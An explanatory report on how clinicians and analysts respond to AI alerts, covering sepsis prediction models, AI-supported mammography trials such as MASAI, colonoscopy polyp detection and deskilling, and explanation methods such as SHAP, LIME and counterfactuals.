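Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap at three hospitals around Boston in their preprint, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They ran the second version of the model without local adjustment and hid its alerts from clinicians, so they could not influence treatment. When the researchers counted each patient once, there were 6 false alerts for each true one and the AUC was 0.86. When they checked every hour whether sepsis followed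 within eight hours, there were 24 false alerts for each true one and the AUC was 0.62.

The usual method of counting each patient once makes the model look better in two ways. For patients with sepsis, Tuttle and colleagues used the highest score from the eight hours before sepsis began, which ignored any earlier false alerts. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so they had less time to set off an alert.

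Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first one. This spares staff repeated messages but can suppress an alert they need. If a nurse correctly dismisses an alert at 09:00 and the system mutes the next eight hours, staff will get no alert when the patient starts to deteriorate at 14:00. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight-hour muting, the AUC fell to 0.53. That probably overstates the harm, since a clinician who has seen the first alert may watch the patient more closely, but it is a good reason to shorten the mute or let a sharp rise in the score override it.

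### TREWS and the problem with prompt answers

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins, has some of the most widely cited results on patient outcomes. A 2022 prospective study by Adams and colleagues covered five hospitals and more than 590,000 patient encounters. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that 6,877 of the patients met the criteria for sepsis. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. *The Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Prognosis of Sepsis* reports that another 2022 study, by Henry and colleagues, linked TREWS to patients receiving antibiotics 1.85 hours earlier.

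All the patients in the mortality comparison in Adams and colleagues' TREWS study had alerts, so it measures the difference between prompt and slow answers, and clinicians do not choose at random which alerts to answer promptly. Suppose that answering an alert has no effect. Of 1,000 patients with sepsis, 500 have obvious infections and a 10% risk of death, and clinicians answer 80% of their alerts promptly. The other 500 have vague symptoms and a 20% risk, and clinicians answer 40% of their alerts promptly. Then 13.3% of the patients with prompt answers die, compared with 17.5% of the rest. This difference of 4.2 points comes only from which patients got prompt answers, and it is larger than the difference in the TREWS study.

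Adams and colleagues adjusted for differences between the patients, but could use only what the records contained. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, rates the study at serious risk of bias for this reason. It suggests that clinicians may respond faster when patients are clearly infected or visibly very ill, and when shifts are better staffed. The true effect could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.3 points. Faster responses to the sickest patients, for example, would make the alert look less useful than it is.

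### COMPOSER in two emergency departments

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared all patients with sepsis, whether or not anyone answered an alert, before and after a model called COMPOSER was introduced. They studied two emergency departments in San Diego, where staff see patients earlier than on a ward. COMPOSER calculates a new score every hour, and it reduces false alarms by marking cases as indeterminate if they are too unlike its training data.

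The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart. The nurse could reply that there was no suspected infection, that treatment was already under way, or that they would tell the doctor immediately. Nurses received 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 each. They left only 5.9% unanswered, and in more than half they said they would tell the doctor. The mix of replies stayed steady over the five months of the study.

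Boussina and colleagues estimate that the alert lowered mortality from sepsis by 1.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 deaths. More patients also received all the recommended treatments, 53.4% compared with an expected 48.4%. But observed mortality fell by only 0.8 points, from 10.3% before the alert to 9.5% afterwards. The rest of the estimated benefit comes from a statistical forecast that mortality would have risen to 11.4% without the alert. A rise is plausible, since the alert ran from December to April and sepsis outcomes tend to be worse in winter, but the result depends heavily on the forecast.

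The number of alerts is another reason for doubt. COMPOSER produced about 1,120 alerts in five months. In earlier tests, about 20% of its alerts were right, which would mean roughly 225 patients with sepsis. Saving 22 of them would mean preventing death in about one in ten, which is close to the entire expected death rate. Unless the alerts were right much more often than in the tests, or these patients were far sicker than average, some of the improvement probably had another cause. Boussina and colleagues suggest that the project may have made staff more aware of sepsis in general.

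### Randomised trials on wards

The largest recent trial, SCREEN, tested a simple rule instead of a machine-learning model. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues ran it in five Saudi hospitals from 2019 to 2021 and published the results in print in 2025. An alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three signs (fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state) within 12 hours. The alerts were hidden on all wards at first, and the researchers then turned them on for five wards at a time, in random order. According to the trial's protocol, *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, each alert went to the bedside nurse, the charge nurse and the medical team, and the bedside nurse and a physician had to acknowledge it.

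Critical Care Reviews, a website that summarises trials, counts 9,447 alerts in the screened group, though its figure for alerts per patient implies a higher total. That is roughly 20 a month for each ward with live alerts. On a ward with 20 nurses, each would be the bedside nurse for about one alert a month, similar to COMPOSER, while charge nurses and doctors would see more. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of the patients who had one, and physicians for 72%. Only 14% of these patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% when alerts were hidden, and 14% had intravenous fluids, compared with 7%, so an acknowledgement was often followed by neither.

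The trial included 60,055 patients, and 3.2% of those with live alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of those with hidden alerts. After adjustment for ward and time period, the risk of death was 15% lower with live alerts. The whole benefit depends on this adjustment, which is reasonable because most live alerts came in the later months, when more patients had COVID-19. Live alerts were also associated with more new dialysis and more *Clostridioides difficile* infections, which antibiotics can cause.

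Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, pooled the randomised trials of ward alerts and monitors. For predictive models, the odds ratio for death was 1.22 (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31), so the models could have reduced or increased deaths. The odds ratio for transfer to intensive care was 0.95 (0.58 to 1.52). Yin and colleagues rate their confidence in all these comparisons as very low.

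Some of the uncertainty comes from what clinicians did during the trials. CoMET displayed risk scores for some beds and not others, and staff tended to move patients who seemed sicker into beds with a display. They evidently valued the scores, but these moves spoiled the comparison.

CONCERN, a system tested in a trial published in 2025, calculates risk from patterns in nurses' record-keeping. It deliberately uses signs of clinical suspicion, though doing so was a flaw in Epic's first model. This can be useful if the alert reaches a doctor who does not yet share the nurse's worry. Patients in the CONCERN group had a lower adjusted risk of death but more unplanned transfers to intensive care. Yin and colleagues warn against treating such transfers as failures, since some may mean that staff recognised a problem sooner.

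### Wearable monitors

Nurses on general wards usually measure vital signs every four to six hours, and each round takes about five minutes per patient, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*. Wearable monitors measure vital signs continuously and can detect a change between rounds. The review found that the monitors consistently help staff recognise deterioration earlier but have mixed effects on length of stay and transfers to intensive care.

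Alarms can easily use up the time that the monitors save. Manual rounds take 20 to 30 minutes per patient per day, and five false alarms a day, each needing a five-minute bedside check, would take 25. The review lists alarm overload among the difficulties that the monitors create for nurses. Switching an alarm off would save more time than dismissing false alerts one by one, but the nurse would then miss the true alerts too.

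Some nurses use the monitors without relying on alarms. *You Can't Be With Your Patients All the Time* reports interviews with staff who used a wearable system's central display to decide which patients to visit first and to follow trends while away from the bedside. The staff found the system most useful for patients who were acutely unwell or had just had surgery. Restricting monitors to these patients would also raise the base rate of deterioration, and therefore the PPV of the alarms.

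Continuous monitoring might reduce deaths. The odds ratio in randomised trials was 0.70, but the interval ran from 0.36 to 1.29, so an increase is also possible. In two of the pilot trials that Yin and colleagues reviewed, many patients stopped wearing the monitor or did not use it as planned.

### Which alerts clinicians answer

Nurses answered 94% of COMPOSER's alerts, while staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. Accuracy may explain part of the gap, but probably not all. COMPOSER's positive predictive value of about 20% in earlier tests is within the range for Epic's second version, so a team can evidently keep answering alerts even when about four in five are false.

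Nurses using COMPOSER each got fewer than two alerts a month, and each of the three possible replies matched something a nurse might do next. Before launch, physicians reviewed hidden alerts as they came in, and the developers adjusted the system in response. The hospital chose nurses to receive the alerts because they open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor may be looking after 15 to 20 patients at once. According to the comment article, much of the success of TREWS came from similar work with nurses and intensive-care doctors, although TREWS and the Epic model also differ in many other ways.

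Five months is a short time to judge whether clinicians will keep answering, since responses in the trial-recruitment study that Ancker and colleagues cite declined over 36 weeks. COMPOSER also combined having few alerts, choosing the right recipient and involving staff in the design, so we can't separate their effects using these studies. A hospital could separate them by using the same model and threshold on every ward and randomly assigning wards to send alerts to either nurses or doctors.

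## AI in cancer screening and the workload of readers

A sepsis alert interrupts a nurse or doctor who is busy with something else. In breast screening, the reader's job is to judge images, so software can reduce the number of readings as well as flag suspicious images. The evidence for AI in screening is also stronger than the evidence for alerts on hospital wards, and includes a trial that randomised more than 100,000 women.

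### Double reading, consensus and interval cancers

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, because each misses some cancers that the other sees. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or about one more for every 2,300 second readings. At a minute per reading, finding one more cancer takes about 38 hours of a radiologist's time, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

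Disagreements and difficult cases go to a consensus meeting, as in the German programme described earlier. Most recalled women turn out to be healthy.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. Some of these cancers grow after the mammogram, but others were already visible on it. Lång and colleagues estimate that 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the earlier images. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, so a good programme should have few of them. Counting them takes years, so early reports usually give only the number of cancers detected.

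### Where software fits in

Software can sort examinations by risk before anyone reads them, so that one radiologist reads the low-risk ones and two read the rest. It can also mark suspicious spots on the images. A use that goes further is to clear examinations that are probably normal without any human reading them. This could save the most work, since over 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. The German programme's safety net works later, on images that a reader has already called normal.

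Readers who see the software's opinion first may follow it when it is wrong (automation bias). With a safety net, they have to form their own view before they see the alert. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, a high score from the software sent the examination to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had found anything.

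### The MASAI trial

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial used AI to sort examinations and mark images. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI arm, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked the images in examinations with scores of 8 or more. Readers looked at these images without the marks before switching them on.

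Readers knew each exam's AI score from the start, and Lång and colleagues intended it to influence them. The researchers expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on exams with low scores, where cancer is rare, and to miss fewer cancers on exams with high scores, where it is common. This design deliberately uses the low-prevalence effect. The table shows how the cancers were distributed among the first 39,996 women in the AI arm, excluding 306 whose images the software failed to score.

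| Risk score | Women | Cancers found at screening | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 72 |

More than half of the cancers were in the 490 examinations that the software flagged as extra-high risk. The figure for scores of 1 to 7 may be too low, because only one radiologist read those images and the table omits any cancer that radiologist missed.

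*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full results. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for interval cancers, sensitivity and specificity.

| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
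| Screen readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Recalls | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Healthy women recalled | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists in the AI arm did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per 1,000 women. They recalled 83 more women, but only seven more healthy ones. Although told to recall every woman the software flagged as extra-high-risk unless the flag was an obvious false positive, they recalled only 38.9% of these women. The same 16 radiologists read for both arms and rolled a die before each session to decide which arm to read, so the result is unlikely to come from better readers in the AI arm.

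### The arithmetic for 1,000 women

Standard double reading of 1,000 examinations takes 2,000 readings. In the AI arm, 72 of every 1,000 examinations scored 10, and another 7 had no score because the software failed. Reading these 79 twice and the rest once takes 1,079 readings, 46% fewer than standard double reading.

The published reduction in readings is 44% because the trial's count includes readings at consensus meetings. Counting each meeting as two readings gives 2,074 readings per 1,000 women with double reading and 1,155 with AI support. These figures match the published totals to within one reading.

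But a consensus meeting takes more time than two ordinary readings, and the count leaves out examining recalled women. Lång and colleagues did not measure the time saved. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) gives deliberately high estimates for Norway: one minute for a reading, 12.5 minutes of radiologists' combined time for a consensus discussion, and an hour for assessing a recalled woman. Applying these times to the MASAI counts gives the following hours of radiologists' work per 1,000 women.

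| Task | Double reading | AI-supported |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | 33.3 | 18.0 |
| Consensus | 7.7 | 7.9 |
| Assessing recalled women | 19.4 | 20.9 |
| Total (before rounding) | 60.5 | 46.8 |

On these assumptions, 44% fewer readings means about 23% less work. The saving would be smaller if radiologists spent longer on each image knowing nobody else would check it. An extra 45 seconds per reading would cancel it.

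Using AI to remove second readings of easy images saves less time than removing the same number of average readings would, because easy images are quicker to read. In PRAIM, a German study by Eisemann and colleagues, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others.

Hovda and colleagues estimate that radiologists at Norwegian breast centres spend 9% of their working time reading screening mammograms, so replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5% of their time, the equivalent of 3.3 full-time radiologists nationally. By their figures, extra recalls would cancel out this saving if the recall rate rose from 3.2% to about 4.8%. In MASAI, the recall rate rose only from 1.9% to 2.1%.

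### Interval cancers and the "12% reduction"

The main purpose of MASAI was to check that using one reader instead of two for most women would not cause more cancers to be missed. The researchers decided in advance to accept up to 20% more interval cancers, a ratio of 1.20. They found 82 interval cancers in the AI arm and 93 in the other, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning it was not worse by more than the agreed margin.

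Press accounts reported the ratio as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The claim appears in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), based on text from *The Lancet*, and in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, whose headline also gets the direction wrong. The difference was 11 cancers among more than 100,000 women. If AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. The data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, rightly describes the reduction as nonsignificant. A trial would need more than half a million women in each arm to have an 80% chance of confirming a real 12% reduction at these rates.

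The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it could reflect overdiagnosis as well as better screening. Sensitivity here is the share of all known cancers that screening found, which was 338 of 420 in the AI arm and 262 of 355 in the other. Randomisation should have given the two arms similar numbers of cancers, yet the AI arm had 65 more. Chance may explain some of these. The rest are either cancers that would have come to light later, which screening aims to find early, or cancers that would never have caused harm, and finding either kind raises sensitivity.

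The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts in each arm, and most of the extra cancers in the AI arm were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. But among invasive cancers, the lowest grade increased the most, from 67 to 100. The researchers plan to study the next screening round, when fewer harmful cancers should turn up in the AI arm if AI is finding them earlier.

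### How readers answered the safety net

PRAIM has the best data on how readers respond to safety-net alerts. In the group with AI support, 3,959 examinations scored high enough for an alert, but readers saw alerts only for the 2,233 they had first judged normal. They accepted 48% of these alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, 12% of the group's total. Of the women recalled after an accepted alert, 38% had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all recalled women in the group.

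If each of the 2,233 examinations took the median of 99 seconds, readers spent about 18 minutes on them per cancer found, compared with nearly three hours for ordinary double reading at 30 seconds per reading.

Eisemann and colleagues write that these 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. Most of them probably would have been, but a second radiologist independently read the same images and might have sent some cases to consensus anyway. About 30% of the 204 were confined to the milk ducts, compared with 17% of the cancers in the control group, so overdiagnosis is a concern here too.

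The 1,156 rejected alerts can't be judged right or wrong until follow-up ends. If one in fifty was right, readers dismissed about 23 cancers, and if one in ten was right, they dismissed about 116. At the lower rate, the readers' scepticism would benefit the programme, but at the higher rate, the programme should probably have a second reader check rejected alerts.

The software also tagged 59% of examinations in the AI group as normal, but radiologists still read them. Among 154,891 such examinations, they recalled 1,905 women and found 20 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read these examinations, cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, instead of 17.6%, and recalls would have been 15% lower. It is hard to judge whether sparing nearly 1,900 healthy women a recall would justify missing 20 cancers, and the calculation does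 not cover interval cancers.

PRAIM's comparison is weaker than MASAI's because it was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI-supported viewer. Some used it for examinations tagged as normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more cancers in the control group. After correcting for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimate that 6.7 cancers were detected per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without. The uncorrected figures are 6.4 and 6.0, so much of the difference depends on the correction. Some of the authors work for Vara, which makes the software.

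### Newer studies and the British trial

Not every recent analysis finds that AI increases cancer detection. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) pooled 13 studies with 1.03 million screening examinations. The cancer detection rate with AI was 1.01 times the rate with double reading (95% confidence interval 0.96 to 1.07), and recalls were unchanged. Some of the studies were retrospective, which may hide part of the benefit, because women whose old images were flagged only by the software had not been recalled at the time to check for cancer.

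Danish results are closer to those of MASAI. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations with AI, while recalls fell by about 20% and readers' workload by a third. The comparison was not randomised. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* reports that AI increased detection by more than 10% in the British GEMINI study, which de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*.

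*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's software in British screening services. On past mammograms, using the software as the second reader cut simulated reading time by 32%. When the researchers ran it on new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the cases differed enough from the earlier ones that they had to reset its threshold. A programme that kept the old threshold could have had far more or fewer alerts than planned.

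The NHS is now running a much larger trial, EDITH, before any national rollout. Its registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), plans for 660,000 women at about 30 centres and assigns whole clinic days at random to one of three arms:

- two human readers, as now
- one human reader, followed by AI to look for cancers that the reader missed
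- AI first, with one reader for low-risk images and two for high-risk ones

Human arbitrators review disagreements in every arm and, in the AI-first arm, all images with a very high score. The researchers will count cancers, recalls and arbitrations, and study how readers' behaviour varies with the AI threshold and how long they have been working. These measurements should cover some of what a count of readings leaves out.

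NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial* reports that recruitment has begun in Cambridge and that the trial, if successful, could free up hundreds of radiologists and other specialists. The president of the Royal College of Radiologists, quoted in LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, warned that the trial would not quickly fix the shortage of radiologists. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030.

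### Colonoscopy: alerts on live video

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds that the evidence of benefit is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy. A mammogram can wait for a second opinion, but in colonoscopy, software draws boxes around possible polyps on the video while the endoscopist moves the camera through the bowel. The endoscopist has to decide at once whether to look more closely, usually with no second reader.

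Researchers usually measure performance by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer. Hassan, Spadaccini and colleagues (2023), in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy*, pooled 21 randomised trials and found a rate of 44.0% with AI and 35.9% without. With AI, inspection took about half a minute longer and endoscopists removed more polyps that were harmless.

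In *Computer-aided detection-assisted colonoscopy* (2020), Hassan, Badalamenti and colleagues counted an average of 27 false alerts per examination, mostly caused by the bowel wall. Endoscopists dismissed most of them at a glance, and the false alerts added only about 1% to the time spent withdrawing the camera. The number of false alerts is therefore a poor measure of readers' workload unless we also know how long each takes to dismiss.

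### Do reviewers lose skill?

Endoscopists who get used to AI assistance might become worse at finding polyps without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 but continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before AI arrived with those in the three months after.

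The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 examinations) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 endoscopists had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from other changes at the same time, and at least one of those changes was large. The centres did 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382, with and without AI, in the second, so the endoscopists may have been more rushed or tired. The patients were also different people, and age and sex capture only some of what affects their chance of having an adenoma.

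The AI-assisted examinations are another reason for caution. Their detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the unassisted rate before the clinics introduced AI, although AI raises detection in randomised trials. Busier clinics or different patients may have lowered the rate in all examinations, but a large loss of skill that AI only partly made up for would produce the same pattern.

Even if AI did cause the drop, three months is a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of examinations. The endoscopists may have kept the skill but searched less actively because they had got used to waiting for the AI to draw a box. A reminder to search carefully might correct that, whereas lost skill would need retraining. A better study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, then test them all without it on the same recorded videos.

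The MASAI mammography trial allows a rough check of whether working with AI makes radiologists worse at reading without it, because the same radiologists read for both arms. If it did, detection should have fallen in the control arm as the trial went on. Radiologists found 5.1 cancers per 1,000 among the first 40,024 women in that arm. Subtracting these women from the final totals leaves 59 cancers among about 12,800 later women, or 4.6 per 1,000. In the AI arm, the same calculation shows that detection rose from 6.1 to 7.2 per 1,000, which Hernström and colleagues suggest could come from readers learning to use the software.

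The decline in the control arm could easily be due to chance, and some of the cancers counted by subtraction may be late confirmations from the earlier group. But a real decline would have made AI look better than it is by weakening the readers it was compared with. EDITH could have the same problem because every centre will run all three arms.

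## What explanations of an alert contain and what they are for

Analysts, ward staff and screening readers must decide how far to trust an alert, and a score alone gives them little basis for deciding. Many systems therefore attach an explanation. For a payment, this is often a bar chart with one bar for each input, such as the amount or the buyer's device. The length of each bar shows how much that input raised or lowered the score. Researchers call this a feature attribution, and a common way of calculating it comes from game theory.

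### Dividing a score among its inputs

Suppose a model's average fraud score is 0.05, and one payment scores 0.40. The buyer used a new device and the amount was high. With only the device, the score would be 0.15, and with only the amount, it would be 0.10. Together the two inputs raised the score by 0.35, and an attribution has to divide that rise between them.

How much each input adds depends on which one the model gets first.

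| Order | New device adds | High amount adds |
|---|---|---|
| Device, then amount | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Amount, then device | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The Shapley value of an input is its average contribution over all possible orders. Here it is 0.20 for the new device and 0.15 for the high amount, which add up to 0.35. For a model with *n* inputs, write *v*(*S*) for the score when the model has only the inputs in the set *S*. The Shapley value of input *i* is then:

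φ*ᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *i*. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*, and the second is what *i* adds to *S*.

Lloyd Shapley devised the Shapley value in 1953 to divide a payout fairly among players who had earned it together. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) describes how to apply it to a model by treating each input as a player and the prediction as the payout. The best-known version is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They proved that, among explanations that add up one number per input, only the Shapley value has three desirable properties. The numbers sum to the gap between the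 score and the average score, a missing input gets zero, and an input's number never falls if the model changes so that the input matters more.

The bars are still easy to misread. On its own, the new device adds 0.10 and the high amount adds 0.05, so the other 0.20 of the rise comes from the two occurring together. The Shapley value splits this part equally between the two bars, and the chart does not show it separately. An analyst who learns that the new device is harmless might subtract its bar from 0.40 and get 0.20, but the model's score without the device information is 0.10.

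### Why two methods can disagree

The number of possible sets of inputs doubles with each extra input, so a model with 20 inputs has more than a million. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) calls training a separate model on each set the brute-force method. Practical methods keep a single model and estimate what it would output if some inputs were missing.

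TreeSHAP does this for models built from decision trees, which are common in fraud detection. A decision tree is a series of questions about the inputs, such as whether the amount is above $300, that ends in a score. When a question is about a missing input, the standard version of TreeSHAP follows both branches and averages the results, giving more weight to the branch that more training cases took. It handles all the sets of inputs in a single pass through the tree instead of working through them one by one.

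LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works with any kind of model. It makes many altered copies of the case, uses the model to score them, and fits a simple linear formula to the scores, counting the copies most like the original most heavily. The weights in the formula are the explanation.

In the example of the two-input payment, LIME's results depend on which copies of the payment it uses. If it counts all four combinations of the inputs equally, it gives 0.20 to the device and 0.15 to the amount, just as the Shapley value does. If it uses only the original and the copies with one input missing, it gives 0.30 and 0.25, which add up to 0.55, although the score rose by only 0.35. Both sets of numbers are correct, but the second measures the effect of changing one input while the other stays the same. With more inputs, the methods can also give different results for which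 input matters most.

Kernel SHAP combines the two ideas by fitting LIME's linear formula with weights chosen to approximate Shapley values. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), it assumes that the inputs are independent. They rarely are in a bank's data. When the method fills in a missing input with values from other customers, it may create an account that is one day old and has 200 past orders. No such account appeared in the training data, so the model's score for it could be almost anything, and that score still affects the bars.

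A team that compares alerts over time should therefore use one method with fixed settings. Analysts also shouldn't give much weight to a small difference between two bars.

### Heat maps

For an image, the inputs are pixels, and a heat map colours the areas that most affected the score. One method covers small patches of the image in turn and records how far the score falls each time. Other methods use the network's internal calculations to estimate how much a change in each area would alter the score.

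A reader who sees a bright patch over a lump on a heatmap knows which area raised the score, but not whether the lump's shape, edge or density was responsible. A patch in the wrong place can be more useful. If the brightest area is a printed label in the corner of a chest X-ray, the model may have learned to recognise the hospital that took the image, and the reader should ignore the score.

The marks that mammography software puts on suspicious regions are usually part of its prediction, although they look like heat maps. The software was trained to find these regions, and researchers can check its marks against biopsies. A heat map made after a model has scored the whole image is harder to check. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and found that some methods still produced nearly the same map, which mostly traced the edges in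 the picture.

### Similar past cases

Experienced analysts often compare an alert with earlier ones they remember. *Case-Based Reasoning for Assisting Domain Experts in Processing Fraud Alerts* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) presents a display that supports this comparison, tested with the Dutch bank Rabobank. The software finds the past cases most similar to the alert and plots them as points around it. Closer points are more similar, and each point's colour shows whether the case was really fraud.

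Deciding which payments count as similar is difficult. Two payments might be identical except that one is for $9,900 and the other for $10,100. If the model's decision tree first splits payments by whether the amount exceeds $10,000, the two go down different branches. Weerts and colleagues therefore also tried comparing the payments' SHAP values. By that measure, two orders for different goods from different cities are similar if the model flagged both mainly because of a new device.

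A simulated reviewer then estimated the chance of fraud from the neighbouring cases, giving more weight to closer ones. Each neighbour's weight was 1/*d*, where *d* is its distance from the alert. With a fraud at distance 1 and legitimate payments at distances 2 and 4, the estimate is 1 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or 57%, compared with 33% if distance is ignored.

These estimates mostly ranked alerts better than the model's own score on the bank's fraud data and on two of three public datasets, but did worse on the third. Comparing SHAP values worked best on three of the four datasets. On the fraud data, the estimates typically needed at least 20 neighbours to beat the score, so showing an analyst only the most similar case would probably not help much.

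This test involved no people, and a program could calculate the same estimate and display it as a number. Weerts and colleagues argue that a single number would hide how it was calculated, so analysts couldn't check it against what they know. For example, an analyst might discount neighbours from two years ago because thieves have since changed their methods. Four of the bank's fraud analysts tried the display and rated its usefulness at 5.6 out of 7 on average, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether they made better decisions.

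The method also needs past cases with known outcomes. Weerts and colleagues point out that the true outcome is often unknown in money laundering, and recommend a separate colour for unverified cases. If a bank instead coloured closed alerts as legitimate, a new analyst would see earlier analysts' wrong dismissals as evidence for dismissing the current alert.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual is an altered version of the case that gets a different prediction from the model. For the payment that scored 0.40, it might be "if the order had been for $150 instead of $400, there would have been no alert". There are usually many such versions, and the software normally selects one with small, realistic changes, since changing the buyer's age, for example, would not be useful.

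Counterfactuals help most when the reviewer can check the input. If a patient's deterioration alert would disappear with a slightly lower breathing rate, a nurse can count the breaths again. But the counterfactual describes only the model's behavior. Slowing the patient's breathing with a sedative would lower the score and could make the patient worse.

In fraud detection, counterfactuals also carry the risk of helping thieves. If an explanation shows that an order below $150 would have gone through, a thief can change the order just as a legitimate customer can.

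### How explanations are supposed to help

In a separate evaluation of SHAP, Weerts and colleagues first listed the benefits they expected from explanations, then tested for them. An explanation could point an analyst to a detail they would have missed. It could also expose bad reasoning, because an analyst who sees that a score depends heavily on something irrelevant will question the alert. When the reasons make sense, the analyst might decide faster. When a case has more inputs than a person can keep in mind, the explanation could narrow them down to a few. If there are only a few inputs to begin with, the explanation might just add to the reading.

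Reviewers might also learn from explanations when to trust the model. An analyst who sees the reasons for hundreds of alerts may notice that those triggered by a new delivery address are usually false, while those triggered by several orders within an hour are usually correct. A sudden change in the typical reasons could be an early sign that fraud has changed and the model is out of date.

The first version of the Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as an input, so explanations of its alerts could have helped doctors. A doctor who had just ordered antibiotics, and saw the order listed as the main reason for an alert, would have known that the alert added no new information.

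### Why an explanation may add nothing

A feature attribution is calculated from the model and the inputs, and nothing else. Write *x* for the inputs and *E* for the explanation. Once *x* and the model are fixed, *E* is fixed too, so:

P(fraud | *x*, *E*) = P(fraud | *x*)

A reviewer who already makes full use of the inputs therefore learns nothing more about whether the payment is fraudulent. Suppose 100 payments have the same inputs as the example, and all score 0.40. If the score is a true probability, about 40 are frauds and 60 are honest. All 100 come with the same chart, which shows 0.20 for the new device and 0.15 for the amount, and it looks as convincing on the false alerts as on the true ones. Weerts and colleagues similarly warn, in their paper on past cases, that knowing why a model made a prediction may not be enough to judge whether it is correct.

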